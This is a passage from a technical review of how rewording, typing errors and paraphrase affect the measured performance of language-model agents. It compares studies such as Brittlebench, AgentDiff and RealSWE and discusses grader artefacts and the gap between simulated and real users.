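Only the variance of qᵢⱼ comes from wording. The rest of the within-task variance comes from chance and would remain if the tester sent the same text every time. A single run gives only a pass or a failure, which does not show whether qᵢⱼ was 1, 0.9 or 0.5. With one run per variant, the two parts therefore cannot be separated, and all the within-task variance is counted as the effect of wording. This makes the brittleness score an upper bound on that effect, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge.

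The bound can be very loose. For the agent with a 70% chance on every task, difficulty contributes nothing, so the brittleness score approaches 100% with many variants, even though wording has no effect. Romanou and colleagues assume that variation between runs is negligible at temperatures near zero. That may be roughly right for short multiple-choice answers, but the coding runs at temperature zero show that it can't be relied on for agents.

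With r runs of each variant, the tester can estimate the variance due to wording separately from the variance due to chance. For each task, they calculate the sample variance of the observed success rates across variants. Some of that variance is chance, because each rate comes from only r runs. The tester estimates the chance part by averaging q̂(1 − q̂) / (r − 1) over the variants, where q̂ is a variant's observed success rate, and subtracts it to estimate the variance due to wording. This estimate can be slightly negative for a single task, so the tester should average it over tasks before interpreting it.

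Even a correct share is easy to misread because it depends on the total variation. Suppose an agent solves 98 of 100 tasks in every wording and the other two in half of the wordings, with no variation between runs. Its accuracy is 99%, but its brittleness score is about 51%, higher than that of the agent in the ten-task example, which fails far more often. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, where sensitivity to wording accounts for much of the remaining difference between results. A brittleness score should therefore appear beside the accuracy and the drop.

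### When the grader causes the difference

All these figures assume that the grader treats originals and variants alike, which may not be true if rewording changes the form of a correct answer. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models at temperature zero on ParaConsist, a set of 150 queries with five variants each. When a query asked for only a label or a single choice, the variants often led the models to reply in conversational prose instead. A grader that looks for an exact match marks these replies wrong even when they contain the right answer.

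A more lenient grader would still have marked most of these replies wrong. Liu and Meng searched for the correct label as a whole word anywhere in the reply and found it in only about 22% of the replies to variants of these queries. Exact matching was therefore only one of several problems. The remaining replies may have included correct answers in different words, wrong answers, and some that never settled on an answer.

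Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates, paraphrased by GPT-4o, and scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the older method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options. For other questions, it used fixed rules to extract an answer. In the newer method, a judge model scored each reply after seeing the question and the correct answer.

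On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models was also much more stable with the judge, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similarly stable results on maths problems, where the fixed rules could recognise equivalent expressions.

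This is convincing evidence that a bad grader can create most of an apparent effect, but weaker evidence that the models are insensitive to wording. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format but not the questions, so the study did not test rewordings like those GPT-4o wrote for the Eiffel Tower question. A stable average can also hide verdicts that flip in both directions. Even when people marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, only 73% of questions across the six benchmarks had the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the share was 52%. This is a demanding standard, since one odd reply breaks the agreement.

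Brittlebench also suggests that scoring does not explain every drop in accuracy. Its models could reason freely before putting their final choice inside an answer tag, and the grader read only the tag, yet typing errors still lowered accuracy. The two studies are compatible because damaging the text of a question is a harsher change than rewording the instructions around it.

Judge models can be sensitive to wording too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), agreement between verdicts ranged from 0 to 0.7 on the kappa scale when the judge's instructions were reworded, where 0 is no better than chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two GPT models compare pairs of responses under two equivalent prompts. Both prompts produced the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions for one model and seven for the other, though ten questions is a very small sample.

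The judging was easier in Hua and colleagues' study because the judge could compare each reply with the correct answer. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as judge changed little for six of the seven models. For Gemini itself, the standard deviation across templates was 2 points with the Gemini judge and 0.5 with the GPT judge. Such a difference matters when the effect of wording is only a few points.

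A tester can measure the grader's own variation by having it mark the same transcripts several times. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, did this three times for each of two models, and the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. When the agents themselves were rerun, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points, so the grader contributed roughly as much noise as the agents did.

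### Graders that inspect the final state

A database comparison avoids most of these faults because it does not depend on how the agent words its replies. If a result flips under such a grader, the agent left the database in a different state, so a misreading of its messages cannot explain the flip.

If an agent's result flips when the input is rewritten, the flip may still be due to chance, because scores can vary even between identical runs. In *AgentLens*, formal checks of the final state accounted for 60.5% of this variance in the overall score, far more than the components that a judge model scored.

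Format can also matter for reasons unrelated to grading. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news articles into categories and return the answer as JSON, a format that programs can read. They wrote three paraphrases of the instructions and ran each version three times. With the original instructions, 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained readable JSON. With one of the paraphrases, only 31.2% did, although the model chose the same category as before for 94% of the articles. Variation between runs doesn't explain the drop, since the original instructions produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the articles. Mistral 7B and Hermes 3 hardly changed.

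How a grader should treat a format error depends on what has to read the output. In one of Qwen's broken replies, the category was right but a list was missing its brackets. A person marking the category would rightly accept this answer. If an agent sent the same text as a tool call, the program would reject it, and the customer would get no refund unless the agent tried again. The grader should therefore accept any clear wording in messages to a customer, and judge tool calls by whether the real software accepts them.

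Many agent benchmarks mix the two kinds of check. In Mei Davis's task, an agent that processes the right return but writes "54 dollars and 4 cents" passes the database check and fails only the text search for the exact amounts. Testers who store the two results separately can see whether a paraphrase changed what the agent did or only how it reported it.

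## How much rewording and typing errors change performance

Published studies estimate that changing the wording reduces an agent's successes by anywhere from almost nothing to half. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tests. One study puts typing errors in about half the words in a question, while some of the paraphrases in another replace only the names of household objects.

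### Typing errors and paraphrases in Brittlebench

The broadest results come from the October 2026 revision of Brittlebench, in which Romanou and colleagues altered eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (maths word problems) and LogiQA (logic). The other two are HumanEval, which requires writing code, and GSM8K, which requires answering school maths problems. The researchers damaged words, added characters at both ends of the prompt, added context such as a persona, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question.

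The table shows each model's average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and the points it lost from four of the edits. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Model | Originals | Typing errors | Small words deleted | Quotation marks added | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
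| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 10.5 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 21.6 | −3.2 |

Typing errors lowered every model's accuracy more than a free paraphrase did, and for most models the difference is large. But few customers type as badly as the test assumed. By default, the code altered each word with a probability of 50%, and each character in an altered word with a probability of 50%. When the researchers varied the number of errors for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the errors increased, so one or two slips should lower it much less than the table suggests.

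GPT-5 is the exception on paraphrases, but it also lost 3.7 points when the researchers put spaces around punctuation marks and 4.0 when they added a persona. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.2 and 1.0 points from the same edits. Because GPT-5 lost about four points from so many different edits, it may not be especially sensitive to paraphrasing. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and only once per question, and its loss varied a lot between benchmarks. The 95% interval for its loss on the most damaging type of paraphrase runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

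The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to about 21% in average performance. The results that match it are Llama 3.1 8B's loss from the quotation marks and the average loss over all edits on HumanEval, which was 20.8 points for Qwen3 32B and 21.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Typing errors did not cause a drop that large on the multiple-choice questions.

Quotation marks and damaged words probably lower scores more by disrupting the form of the output than by impairing understanding. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%, well below chance, so the model must often have failed to put a valid answer where the grader looks for one. On HumanEval, damaged words cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the damage into its code. One program contained "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which has the right logic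 but cannot run. An agent that copies a customer's misspelt name into a database search would fail in the same way, so this fault is worth testing for.

Reasoning before answering helped only a little, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4 on three of the worst word-level edits. Combining edits did far more harm than any single edit. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the two edits could change the effect. Real messages often contain several imperfections at once, so testing one edit at a time may understate the loss.

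### Why some rankings change and others don't

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models, and any swap in rank counts as a change. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B scored less than two points apart on the original inputs, so a small change in scores can reverse their order.

Rank correlations measure how much the order of the models changed. A value of 1 means an identical order, and swapping two neighbours among six models gives 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average was 0.89 for free paraphrases, 0.82 for typing errors, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for added blank lines. The first two averages typically correspond to one or two such swaps. Since each model ran only once, rerunning the unchanged questions could also have produced some of these swaps.

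By contrast, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found stable rankings among 34 models. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, and losing a few points rarely reorders models that far apart. Brittlebench is closer to the situation of a tester choosing between two strong agents with similar scores.

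### Are model-written paraphrases easier?

Romanou and colleagues leave open whether the models cope well with rewording or GPT-4o's paraphrases made the questions easier, and their results don't settle it. If the paraphrases were easier in general, they should help with or without worked examples in the prompt. They helped Llama 3.1 8B in both cases, by 1.9 and 3.2 points, but Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.1 points without examples and lost 3.3 with them.

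Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used rules to limit the generator's changes. In one set of variants, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. In the other, a parser identified the grammatical changes a sentence allowed, such as turning active into passive, and Llama made one of them without changing the words. They tested 23 models, from the tiny Gemma 3 270M to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and grammatical changes by 1.6. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.8 with grammatical changes.

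The synonym result seems at first to conflict with Brittlebench. Llama 3.3 70B, which was tested in both studies, lost 9.3 points on MMLU here but an average of only 0.8 points across Brittlebench's six benchmarks when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary.

A printed example suggests why. The question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", which the generator changed to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation". Its instructions were to preserve technical terms, but "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and a psychology student might also hesitate over the new wording. Some of the 7.7 points therefore come from damage to the questions.

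The study's reading test supports this explanation. Models had to find the answer in a passage, and the generator could not change the answer's wording there. Synonyms lowered the average F1 score by 3.4 points and grammatical changes by 2.7, so most of the difference between them disappeared. This evidence is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in other ways, but it is a good reason to give the generator an explicit list of protected terms for each task.

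Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU. Part of this is a floor effect, because Gemma 3 270M got only 13% of the original questions right, so its accuracy could not fall far. Among models that scored above 55%, synonyms caused a relative loss of about 10% to 15%. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3 4B were at the upper end of that range, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini were near the lower end.

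*On Robustness and Reliability* used freer paraphrases on a larger scale. GPT-4o mini wrote five versions of each of about 53,000 questions, and its 31 refusals were too few to affect the results. The models tested included Mistral Large, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini itself, along with many small ones. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, five did about the same and one did better. Average accuracy was about 59% on the originals and 54% on the paraphrases, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

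This loss of perhaps 4 or 5 points is larger than most of Brittlebench's. The models were older and had to reply with a single number, without reasoning first. Some paraphrases may also have made questions unanswerable. The prompt told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", but one of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks which of four endings best continues a passage. If GPT-4o mini had already finished the sentence, there might be no ending that fits.

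Model-written paraphrases are therefore not always easier than the original questions. A tester could find out whether they are easier than human-written ones by having people and a model paraphrase the same questions.

### A study with the opposite result

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) report that changes to wording do more harm than changes to presentation. They tested ten models: Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The tasks came from GSM8K, MATH (competition maths) and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The models either reasoned in steps or used ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions. The study had 60 cells, one for each combination of model, benchmark and method, plus eight that used other generators.

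Each question had five variants. Two changed the wording, by paraphrase or synonyms. Three changed the presentation, by reordering clauses, changing the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence. The measures were:

inconsistency = share of questions on which the variant's answer differs from the original's answer

gap = average inconsistency for wording − average inconsistency for presentation

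The gap averaged 19.7 percentage points and was positive in 64 of the 68 cells.

Inconsistency is like the flip rate, but it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. It can therefore be high even when accuracy hardly changes, as with Tran's confusable words. In *On Robustness and Reliability*, models that saw each question in six wordings gave more than one answer to about 15% to 30% of questions, a share several times the loss in accuracy.

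A model can also look consistent because it tends to give the same answer whatever the question. Six of the 34 models in that study have almost identical scores of 22% to 27% on every benchmark, as they would if they always picked the same option. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) reports something similar for yes-or-no opinion questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B usually gave the same answer to each paraphrase, but their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with their original answers was only about 0.31, compared with 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

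The choice of measure explains how paraphrasing can change many answers without lowering accuracy much. Neither that choice nor random variation between runs explains why wording mattered more than presentation, since Zhang and Guo measured both in the same way and random variation should raise both rates.

Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflict. *AgentDiff* does not test typing errors, so its results cannot contradict the finding that typing errors reduce performance more than paraphrases do. Its presentation changes most resemble Brittlebench's added characters and context, but they are milder than a row of stray quotation marks. *AgentDiff* also asks for open-ended answers, whereas a multiple-choice question shows the same options each time, which may make a model less sensitive to rewording.

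Differences in severity are harder to rule out. Zhang and Guo compared wording and presentation variants with similar edit distances (the share of characters changed). The gap between the two types was 18.9 points before this matching and hardly changed after it. Three other measures of severity gave gaps of 19 to 21 points. But variants with similar edit distances may not be equally likely to cause misunderstanding, because adding an irrelevant sentence can change as much text as a paraphrase while leaving every word of the question in place.

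*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) classifies each variant on a five-level scale by its measured severity, not the severity the tester requested. A variant requested at level three counts as level two if that is how severe it measures. This would help with Brittlebench's comparison of heavy typing errors with light paraphrases, although the result would still depend on what the scale measures.

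The largest problem with the 19.7-point result is how the variants were made. Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, wrote most of the paraphrases and synonym versions, and Qwen2.5 7B decided whether they kept the meaning. Ordinary code made the presentation changes and checked that every number and question word survived. Errors in the model-written variants would therefore raise inconsistency only for the wording changes.

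The results also depend heavily on the Qwen models. Without them, the gap falls to 11.1 points over 48 cells, which implies an average of about 40 points in the 20 Qwen cells. Zhang and Guo then tested Qwen2.5 14B, which they had kept out of the main study, on 200 questions per cell instead of 20 to 50. The gap was 1.1 points in the cells where they expected a clear one and 0.4 points in the others. They count the result as support because three of the four cells in the first group were positive, but four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time.

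Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. At least 64 of all 68 cells are supposed to have a positive gap, but a table of 28 cells from the main study shows a positive gap in only 14. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro re-judged a sample of decisions, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 cells.

The held-out result deserves the most weight because it had the most questions per cell and came after the researchers had settled on their analysis. A gap of about one point hardly conflicts with Brittlebench. In the same runs, Qwen2.5 14B usually took the same first action after a change of wording, but from the second step its reasoning differed more from the original than it did after a change of presentation. This seldom led to a different answer in these tasks.

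### Rewording requests to agents

Most of this evidence comes from questions that a model answers in one reply. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) describes its models as agents, but they also solve each problem in a single reply, without tools. The study uses 19 science and maths problems and eight transformations: an unchanged copy, a paraphrase, reordered facts, a longer version, a shorter version, an academic setting, a business setting, and a contrast with another scenario. The researchers included the last as a stress test and don't consider it strictly equivalent to the original problem.

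Each version was run once, at a temperature of 0.7, and each reply was scored by its embedding similarity to a reference solution. A result counted as stable if the score changed by less than 0.05.

| Model | Stable results | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1% | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 64.5% | 0.143 |
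| Hermes 4 70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 27.0% | 0.211 |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are more fragile than smaller ones of the same family. Their table supports this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one by both measures, and the two measures give conflicting results for Hermes.

The score is a larger problem, because embedding similarity can miss one wrong number in a solution, just as it can miss a stray "not" in a paraphrase. The study also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. It used 19 problems with one run each, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of models.

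Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested how models turn a request into a tool call, a step that agents perform constantly. Llama 3.1 70B reworded 200 requests, and the grader compared each call with a list of accepted values. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 84.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 96.5% to 82.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 92.5% to 76.5% for GPT-4o mini. The largest relative loss among the nine models was 19%, for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B.

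Most of this loss may come from the grader rejecting correct answers. In one case, a paraphrase changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL" in a request about humidity. Agents entered "Miami, FL" as the location, but the grader accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". Mismatched values of all kinds made up 70% to 90% of the errors, and the researchers attribute most failures to the grading. If every mismatch were harmless, Llama 3.1 70B's loss of 14 points would shrink to between 1.4 and 4.2 points.

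Their other test, which added about three related tools per request, produced relative losses of only 1% to 8%, but some of these losses came from plainly wrong calls. When asked for Manchester United's league position, one agent requested the whole table. A tester who considered only the size of the losses would have put more effort into the wrong problem.

### Agents that have to find things

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (November 2026) reports a much larger effect of paraphrasing. Its agents work in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text, where an agent sees the contents of a drawer or cabinet only after going there. The researchers rewrote each of 226 instructions in 29 ways, giving 6,554 variants. They tested five prompted models and versions of Qwen2.5 that earlier work had trained for these tasks by reinforcement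 learning. The table shows the success rates of some of these models.

| Agent | Original instructions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 24B, prompted | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 82.1% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with GiGPO | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with PPO | 86.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with GRPO | 75.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained with StraTA | 91.6% | 53.2% |

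The agents' relative losses ranged from 21% to 52%. Training had given the best 7B agent a lead of almost 14 points over Qwen3 14B, but the lead shrank to under two points on paraphrases.

Replacing object names with synonyms caused most of the drop in performance. "Put a book in sidetable" might become "put a novel in the end table", while the simulated home still labels the objects "book" and "sidetable". Adding a word, as in "hardcover book", did little harm, and neither did most changes to the verb or the form of the request, but questions and hints were harder for the agents. "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" is a doubtful paraphrase of an order, since a person might answer it without moving anything.

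The agents mostly knew what the synonyms meant. Given a complete list of labels, the trained 7B models matched a synonym to the right label almost 80% of the time. But during a task, trained agents picked up a target they could see over 90% of the time when the instruction used its original name, and only 20% to 56% of the time when it used a synonym. An agent told to fetch a novel can't be sure that a visible "book" is the right object while some drawers are still closed. The training instructions had always used the exact labels, so the agents had never had to decide whether an object with a different name was the target.

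To test this explanation, the researchers added a program that replaces the synonym with the visible label once it estimates that a better match is unlikely to turn up. The best 7B agent's success rate rose from 61.8% to 77.4% without further training. This is strong evidence that mismatched names caused much of the loss.

Multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, because every option is visible from the start. A shop's agent can face it if Mei Davis asks about her "flask" and the order record lists a "water bottle". But the agent can read the whole order or ask her what she means, so a similar loss is less likely. The agents in this study were also small, and many had learned from a handful of fixed sentence patterns.

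### Newer models

The newest commercial models in Brittlebench are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and the function-calling results are older. Later evidence comes mostly from tests that mix rewording with other changes. The Princeton agents, the newest of which date from May 2026, kept 76% to 96% of their accuracy when GPT-4o imitated hurried typing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 lost accuracy in AgentPerturb, but the variants in that test also removed or falsified information.

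*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 620 scientific problems split into 3 to 13 dependent turns. The 13 kinds of change included replacing scientific terms with equivalents and introducing bad data, false premises or misleading advice about method. A language model and human reviewers both had to approve each variant. Changes that disturbed the reasoning, such as suggesting an unsuitable method, lowered task success the most on average. Models that did better on the unchanged problems sometimes had larger drops in success than weaker models.

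The effects of a change could also stay hidden for several turns, as in the coding runs mentioned earlier. In this case, they stayed hidden until the agent reused the affected information.

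## Whether generated variants resemble real requests

A variant can be a fair test even if no customer would send it. Suppose a program scrambles every third word of Mei Davis's message but leaves the order number, the item names and "cheapest" alone. The request is unchanged, so an agent that fails on it has a real weakness. But hardly anyone types like that, so the failure rate on such messages is a poor guide to how many returns will go wrong next month. A message can also be realistic but useless as a paraphrase, such as "need to send something back", which leaves out most of the request.

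A tester can check the fairness of each variant by comparing it with its original, but needs data from real users to find out whether a set of variants predicts performance with them. Chataigner and colleagues check paraphrases for realism, but only by comparing how predictable the original and the paraphrase are to a language model. This filter can reject clumsy sentences, but it doesn't measure whether users write like the remaining paraphrases.

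### What developers leave out

The fullest comparison with real users is RealSWE, for which Kim and colleagues measured how developers' requests differ from benchmark problems and then rewrote the problems to match. They took the first request from each session in *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of recorded sessions with coding agents, and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or for debugging. Language models had produced 542 of these, nearly all of them plans from the coding tool Claude Code, and other software had inserted or wrapped another 273. After removing these and 56 others, such as bare links, the researchers had 718 requests that users had typed.

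GPT-5.4 then sorted the text of these requests by type of information. It did the same for 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks.

| Share that contains | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| A problem statement, alone or with minor extras such as a link | 88% | 7% |
| A problem statement and nothing else | 64.2% | 2.5% |
| The desired behaviour (bug fixes only) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
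| Steps to reproduce the fault (bug fixes only) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| A motivation (feature requests only) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The style differed as well. About 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

To measure how this affects agents, Kim and colleagues built 381 task families, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The variants in a family share the same repository, correct patch and unit tests. GPT-5.4 rewrote each problem as a casual, confident instruction without changing code, error messages or file paths, and the researchers could then include or leave out each type of information. Their main benchmark uses one variant per family. About three quarters of these variants contain only a problem statement, such as a request to add a "skip-checks" option to a named command, and the rest add minor extras.

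Seven models attempted each original and each variant three times, using the same simple agent software. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Change | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
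| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The average loss was 6.4 points. MiMo V2.5 Pro also rose from fourth place to second, gaining 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3). But seven models make 21 pairs, so one shift of this size could easily be due to chance. The study did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at guessing what a developer wants.

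Kim and colleagues got the more useful result by changing one thing at a time. With four of the models, they first changed only the style, then removed the less important information, and finally removed the desired behaviour from bug fixes or the motivation from feature requests. These are the average changes in percentage points.

| Step | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the users' style, keeping all the information | 0.0 | −1.8 |
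| Remove the minor extras and, for bug fixes, the reproduction steps and details of the computer set-up | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Remove the desired behaviour (bug fixes) or the motivation (feature requests) | −8.0 | −3.4 |

The missing description of the desired behaviour accounts for about four fifths of the total loss on bug fixes. The effect was statistically significant for all four models. It persisted when the researchers varied which other information was present, with losses of 6.4 to 10.4 points for the two DeepSeek models. The evidence on motivation is weaker, since only DeepSeek V4 Flash had a significant loss. None of the eight comparisons of style alone was significant, but the style changes did not include typing errors.

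A generator asked to "make this sound like a real user" will probably produce a shorter text, and in RealSWE the harm came from what the shorter text left out. A variant that leaves out information is not a paraphrase, and counting an agent's failures on it as sensitivity to wording would lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Training the agent on casual English won't help it guess an unstated requirement, though it might help if the agent asked the user for missing details.

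Some of these variants may also be unfair. One is a request to fix an error about a duplicate glossary term "caused by different casing", with the warning message included. The agent can't tell from this whether the software should treat the two spellings as separate terms or merge them without a warning, and the unit tests may accept only one of these fixes. Kim and colleagues checked that GPT-5.4 had sorted and reworded the text properly, but not that the remaining text was enough to determine the right fix. The 8-point loss may therefore be due both to weak inference by the agents and to tasks that nobody could reliably solve from the request.

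RealSWE predicts real use better than the original benchmark does, but still only roughly. About 12% of the real requests contained more information than any variant in its main benchmark. The average lengths are almost the same, at 1,417 and 1,427 characters, but the spreads could still differ widely. RealSWE also gives the agent only one message, whereas users in *SWE-chat* push back on the agent's output in nearly every other turn. A developer who got the wrong glossary fix would probably have said so.

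Kim and colleagues contrast their design with *Saving SWE-Bench*, a 2025 paper by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang. That paper also used patterns from real developer interactions to turn benchmark problems into user-style requests, but its rewrites changed several properties of each request at once. An agent's results on such rewrites may reasonably predict how well it will do with developers, but they don't show which change lowered its performance. The Princeton study's naturalistic variants have the same limitation. RealSWE's breakdown suggests that missing information would often be the cause, but this is a guess because RealSWE used a different set of rewrites.

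### Why real requests are not enough

Testing an agent on real requests instead of generated variants wouldn't isolate the effect of wording, because real requests also differ from benchmark problems in what they ask for. In *SWE-chat*, the most common aim is to understand existing code, which a benchmark of patches doesn't test. If an agent solved 60% of formal benchmark problems and 45% of real requests, the gap could come from the wording, missing information, messier code or harder tasks. Separating these causes requires variants that keep the original's task and grader.

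Few real sessions can become tests. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions with new agents, has 109 tasks drawn from 11,260 sessions, or about 1%. It excludes sessions with private code, sessions whose main work depended on passwords or live services, and sessions without a clear outcome. There are good reasons for these exclusions, but the remaining tasks are not a random sample of what developers do.

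Real requests are most useful for deciding which variants to write and how many of each. Kim and colleagues used them this way for information and style. A shop could do the same with its own chat logs by counting how often customers omit an order number, misspell a product or ask for two things at once. The count should leave out text written by software, which can be logged as "user" messages, as happened 815 times in *SWE-chat*.

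None of these studies compared how agents perform on requests reworded by a language model and on the same requests reworded, or typed in a hurry, by people. RealSWE comes closest. It had a judge model compare each request before and after rewriting, and the judge found the rewrite more casual in 80.8% of pairs. Two human annotators found the same in 82.0% of a sample. The rewriting evidently made the requests more casual, as intended, but they could still be tidier than anything a developer would type. A direct comparison would not be hard to run. A hundred people could each read a brief like Mei Davis's and type the message they would send, and the tester could compare how much the agent's performance drops on their messages and on the generator's.

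### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's user simulator with 451 people, who played the customers in all 165 tasks. The researchers kept the agent (GPT-5.2) and the grader the same, then ran 31 user simulators on the same tasks.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The table shows some of the differences in behaviour when GPT-4o was the simulator.

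| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tend to give all their details at once, such as a full name, email address, order number and date, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". If the simulator supplies missing details as soon as it can, a hurried opening message will hurt the agent's performance less than it would from a real customer. This may be another reason why rewording had so little effect on τ-bench in the Princeton study.

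Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They report that simulated customers make hard tasks look harder than they are with real people, and moderate tasks look easier. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it never solved in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it solved in 60% of simulated runs.

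Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to estimate their simulated success rates. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than that figure suggests. The agent would have done better on those tasks in new simulated runs too.

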